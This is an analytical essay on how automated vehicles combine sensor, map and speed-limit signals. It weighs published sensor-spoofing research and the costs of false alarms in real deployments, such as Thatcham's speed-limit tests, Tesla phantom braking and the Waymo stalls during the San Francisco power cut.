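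The minimum rule does not help here, because neither sensor provides a cautious reading. The evidence from physical tests is weaker than the evidence from simulation. A real lidar missed the object in 107 of 108 frames, but the researchers tested both sensors together only in a miniature set-up, where the object escaped detection 85–90% of the time. They also assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the car's fusion algorithm worked.

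Adding radar may not be enough. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes one type of object that fooled lidar, camera and radar. Sensors that work on different physical principles can still share a weakness if they all depend on the same object in the road.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) tested the opposite error, using false camera and lidar data that matched each other to make a detection system report an imaginary car or pedestrian. The attack succeeded in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). The test used altered recordings and no physical equipment. The detector was built around PointPillars, a network designed for lidar data, so the false lidar points may account for most of the attack's success.

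Under the minimum rule, an attacker can make the car brake by faking an obstacle in just one channel. Under a two-of-three rule like BMW's, the attacker would need matching false data in two channels, so stops are harder to force. However, an attacker could then disable the emergency brake by hiding a real obstacle from two channels, whereas under the minimum rule they would have to hide it from all three.

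It is hard to judge how likely such attacks are on real roads. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicles' perception and found that most dealt with one sensor at a time. They list limited real-world testing as a major gap.

There is less evidence about maps and satellite positions. Khan and colleagues mention that false GPS signals can cause severe navigation errors, but the attacks they review are mainly on cameras, lidar and radar. A false position could make a car look up the speed limit for the wrong road. Under the minimum rule, a correct camera reading would protect against a limit that was too high but not one that was too low.

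A falsified map could affect far more cars than a falsified sign, because every car that downloads it gets the same error. If someone lowered the map's speed limits across a city, every car following the minimum rule there would slow down at once. A malfunction in Wuhan in March 2026 gives some idea of the possible disruption. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), which cites the city's traffic police, reports that more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the same evening and that some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes. Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. To guard against malicious map changes, a supplier could hold back any update that sharply lowers many limits until a person has checked it.

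## The costs of overcaution in deployed systems

Cars also brake, slow down and stop for no good reason when nobody is attacking them. To decide whether this is overcaution, a designer has to compare two rules, one more cautious than the other. The more cautious one is overcautious if

extra false alarms × cost of each > missed hazards prevented × cost of each

A single false alarm is weak evidence that a rule is too cautious. A car that brakes for a shadow once a year may still be following a good rule if the same rule stops it from hitting a pedestrian.

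The harm from overcaution is easy to underestimate. An unnecessary stop delays passengers and can block the road for people who never chose to ride in the car. Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Drivers may also get annoyed enough to switch the safeguard off. Under the minimum rule, these problems become more common with each added detector, because any detector can trigger a false alarm on its own.

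### Wrong speed limits on British roads

In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, measured how often cars get the speed limit wrong in ordinary driving. Its team drove just over 4,500 miles in an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 during more than three weeks of testing, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. All three cars have *intelligent speed assistance*, which uses a camera, a map or both to display the current limit and alert the driver to it.

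Thatcham gave each car one score for the share of the distance over which it displayed the right speed limit and another for the share of limit changes it got right. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
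| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

A long motorway with one limit adds many correct miles but only one correct change, which helps to explain why the second score is lower. If every wrong limit stayed on the display until the next change, and all the stretches between changes were equally long, the two error rates would be the same. The MG was wrong at 25.7% of the changes but over only 8.7% of the distance, about a third as much. The BMW's error rate by distance was about a sixth of its rate by changes. So most of the errors were probably brief, or fell on short stretches of road. A brief error matters less if the car only displays the limit, but if the limit controls the car's speed, a few seconds of a false limit are enough to make it brake.

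The scores also leave out the size of the errors. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW was much further out. The Tesla made about 1.8 times as many errors at changes of limit, so if the BMW's errors averaged more than about 18 mph, it did worse than the Tesla when errors are weighted by size.

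All three cars sometimes displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. This becomes dangerous when adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, uses the displayed limit as its target speed. A false 5 mph reading can then cause harsh braking, and a false 100 mph reading can make the car accelerate.

The minimum rule would usually stop the false 100 but not the false 5, and under Argo's one-way rule for unmapped signs, the car might keep crawling well after passing the sign. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that Al-Ani recommends filtering out any reading that is not a recognised limit in that country. That would remove the most absurd readings before the car takes the minimum, with almost no downside. It would not catch a false 20 on a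 70 mph road, because 20 is a real limit on other roads.

Three cars are a small sample, though Thatcham considers their systems representative of 10% of those in new cars. The test compared whole systems, with different cameras, maps and software, so it can't show how much of the error came from the rule for combining signals. The two scores also don't separate limits that were too high from limits that were too low, and only limits that were too low are a drawback of caution.

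### What the European tests count

The MG's 91.3% would be enough to pass the European Union's distance-based approval test. Every new car sold in the EU since July 2024 has had to include speed assistance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the test distance, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. The system must also recognise a speed limit sign no later than two seconds after the car passes it.

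Both requirements cover only standard signs in good condition, without fog, heavy rain or snow. McAfee's taped sign might not count, because the regulation excludes signs if vandalism has materially changed their appearance. A response from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) shows that a 2020 draft also contained an event-based accuracy requirement. The final version uses only distance to measure reliability in real driving.

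Some speed limits depend on conditions such as the weather or the time of day, and the regulation requires a system that cannot take these into account to assume the most common condition rather than follow the minimum rule. On most French motorways the limit is 130 km/h in dry weather and 110 in rain. A car that can't tell whether it is raining would display 130, whereas the minimum rule would give 110 all year. If the system has not determined any limit, it may display an assumed one with a question mark, which is a mild form of abstention.

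Several provisions are meant to keep the system from annoying drivers. A warning sound may last five seconds at most. The driver can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. Where the system controls the car's speed, the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and it may not slow the car faster than 3 metres per second squared. At that rate, dropping from 70 to 30 mph takes about six seconds, so if the system responds to a false limit, a driver behind has some time to react.

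The regulation also requires manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance people drive with the system on and off, how often they override the limit, and how long they wait before switching it off. These data would show whether drivers tolerate the system. National authorities had to send combined figures to the Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. The Commission does not appear to have published any of them. It plans to evaluate the General Safety Regulation, the wider law behind these rules, in 2027, according to ETSC (2026).

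Euro NCAP, an independent organisation that gives new cars star ratings, now scores accuracy using both of Thatcham's measures. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) awards two points for accuracy by distance and two for accuracy by event, on a route of at least 2,000 km through three to five countries. Under the earlier test, which used about 60 miles of road and a test track, Euro NCAP rated the MG's speed assistance "adequate", Autocar reports.

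Euro NCAP counts a change in the displayed speed limit as an event, even if the legal limit has not changed. A display that flickers to 5 mph on a motorway therefore lowers the score, while a test that counted only changes in the legal limit would miss the error. The weighting of points is harder to defend, because a car can earn four points for the accuracy of its readings and eight for a cruise control that sets its speed from them.

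### Teslas that braked for nothing visible

On 16 February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into a more abrupt kind of false alarm, after drivers complained that their Teslas had braked unexpectedly while controlling their own speed. The inquiry took more than four years. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars, all Model 3s and Model Ys from 2021 and 2022.

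NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists about 25,900 reported incidents, excluding duplicates, among 695,000 cars. Typically, a car on a fast road slowed by 10–20 mph over one to three seconds with nothing ahead of it in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

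The danger depends heavily on the driver behind. Suppose a car at 70 mph loses 20 mph in one second and then holds its new speed, and the driver behind does nothing. By a rough calculation, a driver following two seconds behind would reach the car after about 7.5 seconds, which is plenty of time to react. A driver half a second behind would reach it after about 2.2 seconds, which leaves little time to spare if that driver is looking at a phone.

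NHTSA noted that some of the data matched the timing of Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. If Tesla's software had used the radar to confirm what the cameras detected, removing the radar would have let more false detections through. Immature camera software would explain the timing equally well.

Complaints to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The software updates Tesla released in February and March 2022 to address the problem may have worked. But complaints are an imperfect measure. They had risen during news coverage and recalls, and some owners may have got used to the braking or stopped using the feature. NHTSA cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" when it closed the inquiry, but added that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

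### Robotaxis in a power cut

Stopping can do more harm than braking, because a stopped car keeps blocking traffic until someone moves it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

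Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions in one day during a large power cut. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person before acting. Waymo had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In the larger one, the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

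A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits for long. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, the last of them for 15 minutes. Each car is equally cautious in both cases. The difference in San Francisco was that one event made hundreds of cars unsure at the same time, much as one hidden sign can make several signals wrong. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicle safety: "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

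The best figures come from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing that includes some figures Waymo disclosed. It reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is nearly double the number of cars, so it must refer to stoppages.

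A few stoppages had serious effects. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., which stopped new trips but did not clear the cars already blocking streets, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

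SFMTA warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, which by itself caused gridlock and a 40% rise in emergency calls. City staff were also too busy to record every incident, so the true number is probably higher than the 42 in the filing. Waymo's account gives no figure for how often a person's answer kept a car from crossing when it should have waited, so outsiders can't calculate whether the checks did more good than harm.

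Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This makes the cars less cautious, but only in a situation they had already handled thousands of times. The change would not help if some other event, such as an earthquake, raised uncertainty across the whole fleet at once.

### Crashes that the safeguards prevent

However, there is good evidence that automatic emergency braking prevents crashes. A 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared crash rates for cars with and without the technology. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often and had 56% fewer such crashes with injuries.

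Cicchino's study also found that the same cars were hit from behind 20% more often. False alarms don't explain all of that increase, since a car that brakes hard for a real obstacle can also surprise the driver behind. Suppose that without the technology, a group of cars would have run into others 100 times and been hit from behind 100 times. With it, they would run into others 50 times and be hit from behind 120 times. The total would fall from 200 to 170, or 15% fewer crashes. That is still worthwhile, but much smaller than the headline 50% reduction, and some of the harm would move to people in other cars.

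For speed assistance, the numbers rest more on calculation. The European Commission's reasoning, in a document from the Council of the European Union, is that even slightly lower speeds do a great deal to prevent crashes or make them less severe. A rule of thumb from the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson supports this. It takes the number of fatal crashes to vary with the fourth power of average speed, so if the average falls from 50 to 48 km/h, the number of fatal crashes falls by

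1 − (48/50)⁴ ≈ 15%

Later research suggests a weaker effect on urban streets. The rule also describes what happens when traffic as a whole slows down, but doesn't measure how much speed assistance slows traffic.

### Drivers who switch the safeguard off

A safeguard prevents crashes only while it is on. In January 2025 the British consumer group Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners. Its *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports that 46% of people with speed assistance switched it off at least some of the time, and 34% did the same with emergency braking. One driver complained that her car often misread speed limits and had shown 80 mph in a 30 mph zone.

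False alarms are only part of the reason drivers switch off assistance features. Most of those who switched off speed assistance told Which? that they didn't need it, which people might also say of a system that never made a mistake. A Monash University survey of more than 500 Australian drivers offers slightly more direct evidence on trust. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch*, 20% had switched off some driver-assistance feature, and 41% of those did not trust the technology to work correctly. These surveys rely on self-reports and do not show that more false alarms make a driver more likely to switch a feature off, though it would be surprising if they didn't.

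How often a system intervenes seems to strongly affect whether drivers use it. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59% of more than 500 lorry drivers surveyed in Germany did not use their assistance systems continuously. According to Trans.info, a transport news site, about 56% of the drivers did not regularly use lane-keeping assistance, which may act many times an hour, compared with 16% for speed assistance and 5% for emergency braking. Drivers may tolerate false alarms from a system that acts rarely and protects them from something serious. Training could also be a factor, since about a third of the drivers had received no instruction.

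Figures for how many drivers turn off automatic emergency braking vary widely. Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts* reports that collision warning or automatic braking was on in 94% of the vehicles in an American study, partly because many cars do not let the driver disable it. By contrast, Carscoops reports that 21.3% of drivers disabled automatic braking in a 2026 survey of 1,350 British motorists, commissioned by a car dealer. Many of them found such systems too aggressive.

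The effect on safety is easy to estimate. If a safeguard prevents a share e of crashes while it is on, and a share s of driving takes place with it off, it prevents

e × (1 − s)

of crashes overall. Take Cicchino's 50% for e and suppose that s is 21.3%, as it would be if the people who disable automatic braking drive as much and as safely as everyone else. The system then prevents about 39% of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. Now suppose an engineer makes the brakes more sensitive, so that they prevent 60% of those crashes while they are on. If the extra false alarms raise s above about 34%, the more sensitive system prevents fewer crashes than the old one did.
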